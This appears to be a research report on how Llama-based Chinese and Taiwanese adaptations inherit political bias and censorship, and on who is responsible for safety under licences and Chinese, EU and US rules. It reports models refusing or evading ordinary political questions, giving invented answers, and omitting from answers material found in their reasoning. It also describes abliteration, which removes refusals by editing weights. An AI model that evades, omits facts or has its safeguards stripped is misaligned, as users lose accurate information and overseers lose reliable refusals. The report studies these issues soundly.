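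The team's main safeguard was its choice of text. National Taiwan University's *TAIDE* states that the project used only licensed data and added 24,720 Chinese characters and common words to the vocabulary. Getting the licences was slow. The Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, investigated after the CKIP incident and reported in 2025 that the TAIDE team had negotiated with each owner separately. The team obtained 58 datasets from public bodies, only two of which were complete on the government's open-data site. Four of 186 government websites had waived copyright. The public Central News Agency asked for payment, while the private news site ETtoday was willing to provide its text for free.

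The digital ministry had also offered about 1,700 datasets, but the team used none of them. Most open government data consists of statistics and lists, which are little use for teaching a model to write. The ministry has since begun a shared corpus for AI training. The first release has 600 million tokens of Traditional Chinese, according to Mashdigi's *The department of data science and technology has launched the beta version*. That is about a sixth of the size of the Basque corpus that Sainz and colleagues used.

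Carefully selecting training data can't remove what Llama learned before the TAIDE team received it. One expert told the Control Yuan that building on a foreign model is like teaching a foreign student, who keeps an accent no matter how long the lessons last. The council said that TAIDE understood Taiwanese culture and usage better than comparable models. But the council developed it for five tasks (translating into English, translating from English, summarizing, writing articles and writing letters), and good results on those are weak evidence about the political views the model expresses.

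### How political views enter a model

Pretraining text is the earliest source of a model's political and cultural views. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, a 2021 study, compared word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent word meanings) trained on Baidu Baike, which operates under Chinese censorship, with embeddings trained on Chinese Wikipedia. Classifiers built on the two sets of embeddings labelled some news headlines differently.

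Script is a strong clue to a text's origin, since the mainland uses Simplified characters and Taiwan and Hong Kong use Traditional ones. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, counted political terms in 740,000 Chinese web documents. Passages about Taiwan used the PRC's terms 3.7 times as often in Simplified as in Traditional characters. A developer who makes up for a shortage of Taiwanese text by converting mainland text to Traditional characters therefore risks teaching the model to give mainland answers in that script too.

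Later training stages can add other views. Instructions translated from English carry assumptions from the source culture, and a teacher model's answers carry assumptions from that model. Developers can also set a model's politics deliberately. Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, moved models to chosen points on the political spectrum by instruction tuning with modest amounts of politically aligned data. Preference training could do the same by marking one political answer as better than another, because the loss treats a political preference like any other.

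### The same question in two scripts

Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature who also teaches at a university, ran an experiment that isolates the effect of script. It used 16 pairs of statements about sovereignty. One statement in each pair fits the position of the Republic of China (ROC), Taiwan's official name, and the other fits the PRC's. A program converted the Traditional version to Simplified characters without changing the words. The models answered yes or no, and the score is the average over all pairs of

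$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{ROC statement}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{PRC statement})$$

A model that always accepts the ROC statement and rejects the PRC one scores +1, and a model that does the opposite scores −1. The subtraction largely cancels any general tendency to say yes.

Ko tested compressed versions of two models, NVIDIA's American model Bolt and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Neither is a Llama model. The table also includes copies that other people had edited to stop them from refusing.

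| Model | Traditional | Simplified | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| Bolt, edited | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 |
| Qwen | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, edited | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| Qwen, edited, with a system prompt | +0.97 | +0.95 | +0.93 |

Bolt's probability of agreeing with the statement "Taiwan is part of the PRC" was 91 percent in Simplified characters, 6 percent in Traditional characters and 3 percent in English. Poor Chinese does not explain the gap, because all the models scored at least +0.92 in every script on similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea.

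Wording also affected the results. When Ko replaced "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)", Bolt's figure fell from 91 percent to 23 percent. Using this name and the PRC's full name raised every model's average score, but the gap between the scripts remained.

The slant of web text in Simplified Chinese could explain Bolt's behaviour. But NVIDIA also lists training data generated with Chinese-made models, so the experiment can't separate the effect of pretraining from the influence of those models. NVIDIA says it tested the model for unwanted bias only in English.

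In an earlier study, *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Ko asked 17 models ten open questions about Taiwan in Traditional Chinese and English. Llama 3.3 70B passed nine in each language, while DeepSeek-R1 passed none in either. Ko reports inconsistent answers from 15 of the models, but the published results show differences between the languages for only 12.

DeepSeek's chat model passed five questions in Chinese and one in English, which Ko interprets as a sign of deliberate propaganda for foreign readers. The four questions on which the results differed are too few to support that conclusion. If a model were equally likely to fail in either language, it would do better in the same language on all four 12.5 percent of the time.

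The scoring also favored the ROC's position. An answer failed if it contained certain PRC phrases, and it could pass only if it acknowledged the ROC's sovereignty and self-government. Ko concedes in a later paper that such rules often fail answers even when they only attribute the PRC's claim to Beijing or deny it.

### Refusals and omissions in Chinese-made models

Pan and Xu (2026) covered a wider range of Chinese politics in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. They put 145 questions to four Chinese-made models and five American ones, including Llama 2, and repeated each question 100 times. Many of the questions concerned protests, dissidents and other subjects that Chinese authorities have censored.

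When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of them, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the American models refused more than 2.8 percent. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese-made model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

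Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese-made and American models, which suggests that Chinese training text was not the only cause. The gap between the two groups also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese-made models, came out before China's 2023 rules on generative AI took effect. Its academic origins could also explain its openness, and Pan and Xu caution that their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

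Counting only explicit refusals understates how often models avoid political questions. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that models evaded the question without explicitly refusing in 23 percent of Chinese-language political answers but only 2 percent of English ones. Its tests used identical requests about collective action in China, in foreign countries and in places with invented names. The Chinese models treated the invented places like the foreign ones, so their extra caution was specific to China.

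Models developed outside China also avoid some subjects. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures in six languages. They found that models from all three groups refused to answer or selectively omitted information, mostly in ways tailored to the developer's home audience.

### Does DeepSeek-R1 pass its politics to Llama?

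Llama models distilled from R1 are a good test of whether a teacher model influences its student's political views, because R1 passed none of Ko's ten questions and Llama 3.3 70B passed nine. A Llama trained on R1's answers could end up close to either, but Ko's 17 models did not include one.

Ko cites a 2025 study by Naseh and colleagues, who found that R1's censorship persists across languages and transfers to models distilled from it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) audited DeepSeek's own model and found few outright refusals. More often, the model's final answer omitted material that appeared in its written reasoning, especially when the prompt mentioned the Chinese government or calls to mobilise. The audit contrasts its results with earlier research that found a much higher rate of censorship in R1's Qwen distillations.

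The Qwen result is ambiguous because some of the censorship could come from Alibaba, which had trained those models before DeepSeek distilled R1 into them. The Llama versions make a cleaner test, particularly the 70B one, because it started from a chat model, and researchers can ask the same questions of that model and the distilled version. A fair comparison would use simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese and English, and would score the reasoning separately from the answer. It would also include questions about subjects other than China, to check whether distillation had changed how often the model refuses in general.

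### Can a developer remove the behaviour?

The edited models in Ko's script experiment are "abliterated", meaning someone changed their weights to remove the refusal direction. The original Qwen refused in 23 of 27 responses about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and the edited one never refused. Its sovereignty scores also rose by 0.21 to 0.34. But it still agreed that Taiwan is part of the PRC in all three versions of the question, and it sometimes used official Chinese names for the events of 1989 as if they were neutral.

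The edit barely changed Bolt's stance and mainly made the model more likely to agree with statements from both sides. When asked in Chinese whether they supported Taiwan independence, the original and edited Bolt models evaded the question 8 times out of 12, replying only that NVIDIA's researchers had trained them. This was probably a learned reply rather than a refusal, which would explain why removing the refusal direction didn't remove it. Abliteration gives a model no new information and can only expose the answer it would have given if it hadn't refused.

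Ko also tried to close the gap between the scripts by shifting the model's internal state, but this did not work. A four-sentence system prompt nearly closed it (last row of the table). The prompt told the model that the ROC is a sovereign state outside PRC jurisdiction, so the near-perfect scores measure how well Qwen follows instructions. Ko expects that a prompt making the opposite claims would work too.

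Unlike either method, retraining can supply missing facts. Rozado's results suggest that a modest dataset could change a model's stance, but making its answers accurate is harder. A developer who retrains a censored model would need to check for invented and incomplete answers as well as refusals. Ko mentions that Perplexity, an American AI search company, has offered a less censored version of DeepSeek, but Ko did not test it.

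### Local norms, universal standards or the user's choice

The argument for having a model follow local norms is that people use it under particular laws and institutions. Governments on both sides of the Taiwan Strait accept this in some form. China's rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and Taiwan's Control Yuan treats Taiwanese training text as a matter of cultural survival. CKIP-Llama-2-7b also failed by a Taiwanese standard, since its answers would have been right in Beijing. But it is hard to decide whose views should define local norms, because a government's rules may differ from its people's views. Those rules can also require a model to withhold facts.

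That last problem is the best argument for universal standards. The claim that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist is false everywhere, and whether soldiers fired on civilians in 1989 does not depend on the script of the question. Universal standards are harder to defend on contested matters, because someone has to decide what they say. If American companies do so by default, their choices affect users in other countries who had no say.

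The default answers of English-centred models also reflect particular values. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and measured how favourable the descriptions were. The results varied with the model's region of origin and the language of the prompt. American models also differed among themselves on progressive values, so no single Western position could serve as a neutral baseline.

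Rozado gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models, and most came out left of centre. Five base models did not, which might mean that chat training adds the lean, but their answers were too incoherent to be sure. In Taiwan, Lee-Feng Chien, an industry adviser to the cabinet, warned that English material influences ChatGPT's Chinese answers and gradually makes them more American. Keeping mainland views out of a Taiwanese model would therefore not make it neutral.

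Letting users choose which views a model expresses avoids giving one authority control over every answer. Open weights make this practical, and Ko's system prompt shows that it can take very little text. But someone still has to set the default, and users can choose a model that confirms something false. Pan and Xu add that less informed users often ask a model for basic facts, so refusals and inaccurate answers directly keep them from learning those facts.

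The three positions are easier to reconcile on facts than on Taiwan's status. A developer could aim to give the same facts in every script, attribute disputed claims to the governments that make them, and let users choose the terminology. Such answers might still break China's content rules. They could also have failed Ko's first benchmark, which rejected certain PRC phrases even when a model was only reporting Beijing's position.

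## Who is responsible for the safety of an adapted model?

In practice, responsibility falls mostly on the company that offers the model to the public. Meta's licence makes developers responsible for languages that Meta doesn't support, China regulates whoever runs a public service, and the EU will rarely treat a language adaptation as a new model. None of these rules clearly requires a team that only publishes adapted weights to check whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

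An adapted model usually passes through several hands, though one organisation can have more than one of these roles:

| Party | Example | What it controls | What it often can't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Meta | Pretraining, first safety training, licence | Who uses the weights, and for what |
| Adapter | Cui and colleagues | Further training in the new language | What Meta's training data contained |
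| Host | Hugging Face | Which models it offers for download | What people do with their copies |
| Deployer | A company running a Chinese chatbot | System prompt, filters, monitoring | How the others trained the model |

### Meta's licences and use policy

Meta licensed the first LLaMA for non-commercial research only, and researchers had to apply to Meta for the weights, so Cui and colleagues could not publish complete Chinese models. They published only the weights they had trained, a 770 MB download for the 7B Chinese LLaMA, compared with about 13 GB for the full model. Users had to get the original weights themselves and run a script to merge the two.

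Releasing only Chinese Alpaca's add-on weights respected LLaMA's licence but gave Meta little control, because unofficial copies of LLaMA were already circulating online. It also made responsibility for refusals unusually clear, because Meta had given the original model no safety training and Chinese Alpaca's refusals therefore came from the add-on weights.

Meta has allowed commercial use since Llama 2, with conditions. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* and Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* set much the same ones for anyone who distributes an adapted model:

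- include a copy of the licence and Meta's copyright notice;
- display "Built with Llama" prominently;
- put "Llama" at the beginning of the model's name;
- follow the law and Meta's acceptable use policy.

The naming rule also covers models trained on a Llama model's answers. Meta banned using answers from Llama 2 and Llama 3 to train other models, but dropped the ban from Llama 3.1 onwards. Names that follow the rule help users trace a model's origin, but not every developer complies. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, for example, has "Llama" at the end of its name instead of the beginning.

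Meta's use policy for Llama 4 bans certain uses, such as operating critical infrastructure. The most relevant clause for adapters requires them to "appropriately disclose to end users any known dangers". A team that finds its Kazakh model giving unsafe answers would have to warn users. But the clause also gives adapters a reason not to test their models, because a team that never tests has no known danger to disclose.

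Meta lets developers fine-tune Llama for unsupported languages such as Chinese, but leaves developers responsible for safety in those languages. ConductAtlas' *Llama 4 model card*, a summary of Meta's card, describes such use as out of scope.

### Llama and China's military

The limits of the use policy became clear in November 2024. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described a paper by six Chinese researchers, some of them from the Academy of Military Science, the People's Liberation Army's leading research body. The researchers had adapted a 13B Llama model into ChatBIT, a chatbot for gathering and processing military intelligence. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

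Meta's policy prohibits military use and espionage. A Meta director told Reuters that any use by the Chinese military was "unauthorized", but Pomfret and Pang note that Meta has few ways to enforce its terms on public models. Meta can't see the prompts or outputs of downloaded copies. ChatBIT became public because its developers published a paper, not through anything Meta learned from the licence.

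It isn't certain which licence terms applied. The Reuters report names Llama 2 13B but gives its release date as February 2023, when Meta released the first LLaMA. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* calls the model Llama-13B. If it was the first LLaMA, the research-only licence would have applied.

Nobody outside the project has confirmed how well ChatBIT works. Its developers reported that it beat some models about 90 percent as capable as GPT-4, without explaining how they measured this. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that they had achieved much, because they used only 100,000 military dialogues while most models train on trillions of tokens. That comparison is misleading because the trillions of tokens are used in pretraining, which Meta had already done, and 100,000 examples is a normal amount for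 fine-tuning. Llama3-Chinese-Chat used about as many preference pairs.

The same Reuters report describes two other papers, one in which researchers at a state aviation company used Llama 2 for training in electronic warfare, and one on using Llama for "intelligence policing". RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, points out that people can modify open models for purposes their developers never intended. A licence can deter companies that have a reputation and assets to lose, but it does little to deter a foreign military.

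### China's rules for public services

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, issued in July 2023, regulate services that generate content for the public in mainland China, rather than model weights. They hold the service provider responsible for that content, even if someone else trained the model. They exclude research and internal company use, so they probably don't apply to a team that only publishes weights for research.

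Article 17 of the measures requires providers of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms (Library of Congress, 2023). The phrase is broad enough to cover a general chatbot. The measures also count companies that offer a model through a programming interface (API) as providers.

The Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, an undated guide for companies, describes two routes to approval. One is a full filing, for which the company assesses its own service and submits a safety report, its blocked keywords, test questions and test accounts. One test account has the company's extra content filters and another does not, so officials can examine the model separately from its filters. The provincial internet regulator reviews and tests the service, then the national regulator reviews it.

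Registration, the lighter route, is for services that directly call a model someone has already filed, and it does not require a safety report. By the end of 2025, companies had completed 748 filings and 435 registrations, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) adds 48 filings and 46 registrations for January and February 2026.

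### Can a Chinese service use Llama?

In February 2024, TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). It required providers using a third party's foundation model to choose one already filed with the regulator. This came close to excluding Llama, because a company could build a public service on it only if someone had filed it. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* describes such documents as often provisional but widely followed.

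The rule does not appear in the national standard that followed, GB/T 45654-2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). The standard took effect on 1 November 2025. The same agencies' May 2024 draft, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), had already left the rule out. The "T" marks the standard as recommended rather than compulsory, but its text says that it supports filing and registration.

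Under the current wording, a company could submit a Llama-based service for a full filing. Approval is uncertain, because the standard doesn't specify whether officials may still apply the old rule. The company could not use the lighter registration route unless someone had filed the model its service called.

Training data could be a further obstacle. The standard requires providers to assess their data sources and reject any in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". Its definition of training data includes pretraining data, which Meta has not published for Llama. The standard has no separate procedure for data that another company used to train the base model.

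Building on a Chinese model avoids some of this uncertainty. When Mercedes-Benz became the first foreign-owned company in Beijing to complete a national filing, its in-car assistant used a model from Douyin, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025).

### What the Chinese tests require

The 2025 standard sets pass marks for both harmful content and refusals:

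| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% contain none of 31 listed risks |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The 31 risks include subversion, separatism, discrimination, privacy violations and copyright infringement. The questions a model should answer include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model that avoids every question about Chinese politics should fail. But the provider compiles its own question banks, and it could classify a sensitive question as one to answer or one to refuse.

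The samples are also small for such exact pass marks. A model that really refuses 93 percent of the questions it should refuse would still pass a 300-question test about one time in ten.

Unlike Meta's licence, the standard addresses languages directly, since the question banks must cover every language the service supports. But the minimum sizes apply to each bank as a whole, not to each language, so a company that adds Uyghur to a Chinese chatbot could meet them with mostly Chinese questions. The standard also calls for a new safety assessment after important model updates. This should catch cases where a retrained model answers questions it used to refuse, if the new test questions are in the right language.

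In Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B gave few unsafe answers to direct requests in Chinese and rarely refused harmless ones. The tests did not cover the political content that comes first in the standard, so they are poor evidence of whether a Chinese regulator would pass the model.

### When does the EU treat an adapter as a provider?

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as documenting the training process. Under European Commission guidelines (2025), someone who modifies a model becomes a provider too only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train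 the original.

Training compute is roughly six operations for each parameter and token. Suppose a team trains Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens, on another 100 billion:

$$\frac{6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (1 \times 10^{11})}{6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13})} = \frac{4.8 \times 10^{21}}{7.2 \times 10^{23}} \approx 0.7\%$$

The team would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to cross the line. Real adaptations don't come close:

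| Adapted model | Added tokens | Original pretraining | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese LLaMA Plus 7B | 30 billion | 1 trillion | 3% |
| Swallow (Japanese) | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 5% |
| Llama-Krikri 8B (Greek) | 110 billion | 15 trillion | 0.7% |
| Latxa Instruct 8B (Basque) | 3.5 billion | 15 trillion | 0.02% |

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that even a developer who exceeded the threshold by adapting someone else's model would have duties only for the modification. It adds that the threshold doesn't apply to the original developer, whose later training counts as part of the same model's life cycle.

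Compute is a reasonable measure of how much capability a modification adds to a model, but a poor measure of how much safety it removes. Abliteration, which edits out a model's refusals, takes almost no compute. Adapting Llama to Basque took about a five-thousandth of the compute used to train the original model, yet it seems to have weakened the 8B chat model's refusals in English. The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat a change that used little compute as significant.

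Below the threshold, the original developer keeps its duties for the model, and whoever builds the model into a product is responsible for the resulting system. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* mentions an exception for developers that explicitly exclude the EU market, whose duties for the model can pass to the company that brings it into the EU as part of its product.

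Meta's licence makes this exception hard to apply. It doesn't grant people or companies based in the EU rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which process images as well as text. Both released Llama 4 models are multimodal, so a Greek or Basque team that adapted Llama 3.1 would need Meta's permission to adapt Llama 4. Companies based elsewhere may still sell products containing these models in the EU. Meta blamed the restriction on "regulatory uncertainties", according to The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models*.

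Some open models are exempt from part of the EU AI Act. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that their licences must allow use, modification and distribution without commercial restrictions. Llama's licence probably doesn't qualify, because services with more than 700 million users need separate permission from Meta. Anyone who adapts Llama passes on Meta's terms with the model, so an adapted version probably wouldn't qualify either. Meta declined to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models.

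### American companies and Chinese models

American politicians also worry about American companies using Chinese models. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report comparing Chinese open models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and later had to remove it at great expense.

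The investigation began in April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and extended to the delivery company DoorDash in July, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026). The companies disclosed details of their use of Chinese models, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, one of which helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models.

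Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer. Like a Chinese company using Llama, they have the weights and a licence, but no supplier who has promised to fix a fault. Running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China, as the committees acknowledge, but it doesn't change what the models learned in training.

The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A company can keep running downloaded weights even if the developer disappears, and it can usually replace them more easily than a carrier can replace its masts, though DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months. The stronger concern, which the chairmen list among their findings, is that a model could behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss.

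*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen want to bar Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives. These recommendations are not law. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), published by the Chinese state outlet Global Times, quotes experts who called the inquiry political and warned of higher costs for American companies. The concern about costs is real, since the chairmen found no American open model that matched the Chinese ones on price and performance.

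A ban based on nationality would also have to define a Chinese model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, which is part American and part Chinese, would be hard to classify. The chairmen's proposal to find out which models are running in the United States would be useful even without a ban, especially if the records showed which models each one was derived from and who retrained it.

### Who is best placed to test?

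The team that adapts a model is usually best placed to test what retraining changed. It has both versions of the model, knows what data it added and normally includes speakers of the language. Running a few hundred harmful prompts is also little work compared with training on billions of tokens, although harmless prompts and native-speaking raters would add to that work.

Those who adapt models also have reasons not to publish bad results, and many are university groups with no staff to maintain a model after the project ends. A host such as Hugging Face could help by asking for safety results in both languages before it promotes a model. It could not reasonably test every upload, but it could start by testing the few models that many people use.

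Only the deployer sees the finished service, including its system prompt and filters, and the requests that real users make. It also knows which country's law applies. This makes it the natural party to monitor failures after launch, but a small company may be unable to tell whether a problem began with Meta or with the developer that adapted the model. It also needs test results from both to choose a model.

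Public bodies are better placed to write the tests. The safety institutes' joint exercise showed that native speakers catch errors that a model judge misses, and few developers who adapt models could afford to repeat that work in ten languages. A shared set of prompts would also stop developers from choosing only the questions their models pass.

### Should original developers have more duties?

Only the original developers can put safety data into pretraining, which seems to help refusals survive later training. Their improvements can also reach many languages at once, as the refusal training by Neuwinger and colleagues did. Having hundreds of downstream developers repeat such work would be wasteful, and large developers have far more money for it.

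The main argument against holding the original developers responsible is that they can't control what others do with the weights. Meta could train a model to refuse every harmful request in Chinese, and someone could remove the refusals the next day. Making Meta liable for that would give it a strong reason to stop releasing weights. Speakers of languages with little written text available would lose the most, because they have the fewest alternatives. Meta's exclusion of European developers from Llama 4 suggests that companies respond to legal uncertainty by withholding models, although Meta was also lobbying against the rules at the time.

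Tying a developer's duties to the languages it officially supports could also backfire. Meta could avoid those duties by shortening its list of supported languages, even though its models would still respond in the languages it removed.

A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. Developers could publish how often their model gives unsafe responses and how often it refuses harmless requests, along with the prompts they used. They would do this for each language the model can write reasonably well, whether or not they officially support that language. This would make them responsible for the model they released, but not for every later change. Adapters would have a baseline for testing their own versions, which Meta does not currently give them for Chinese.
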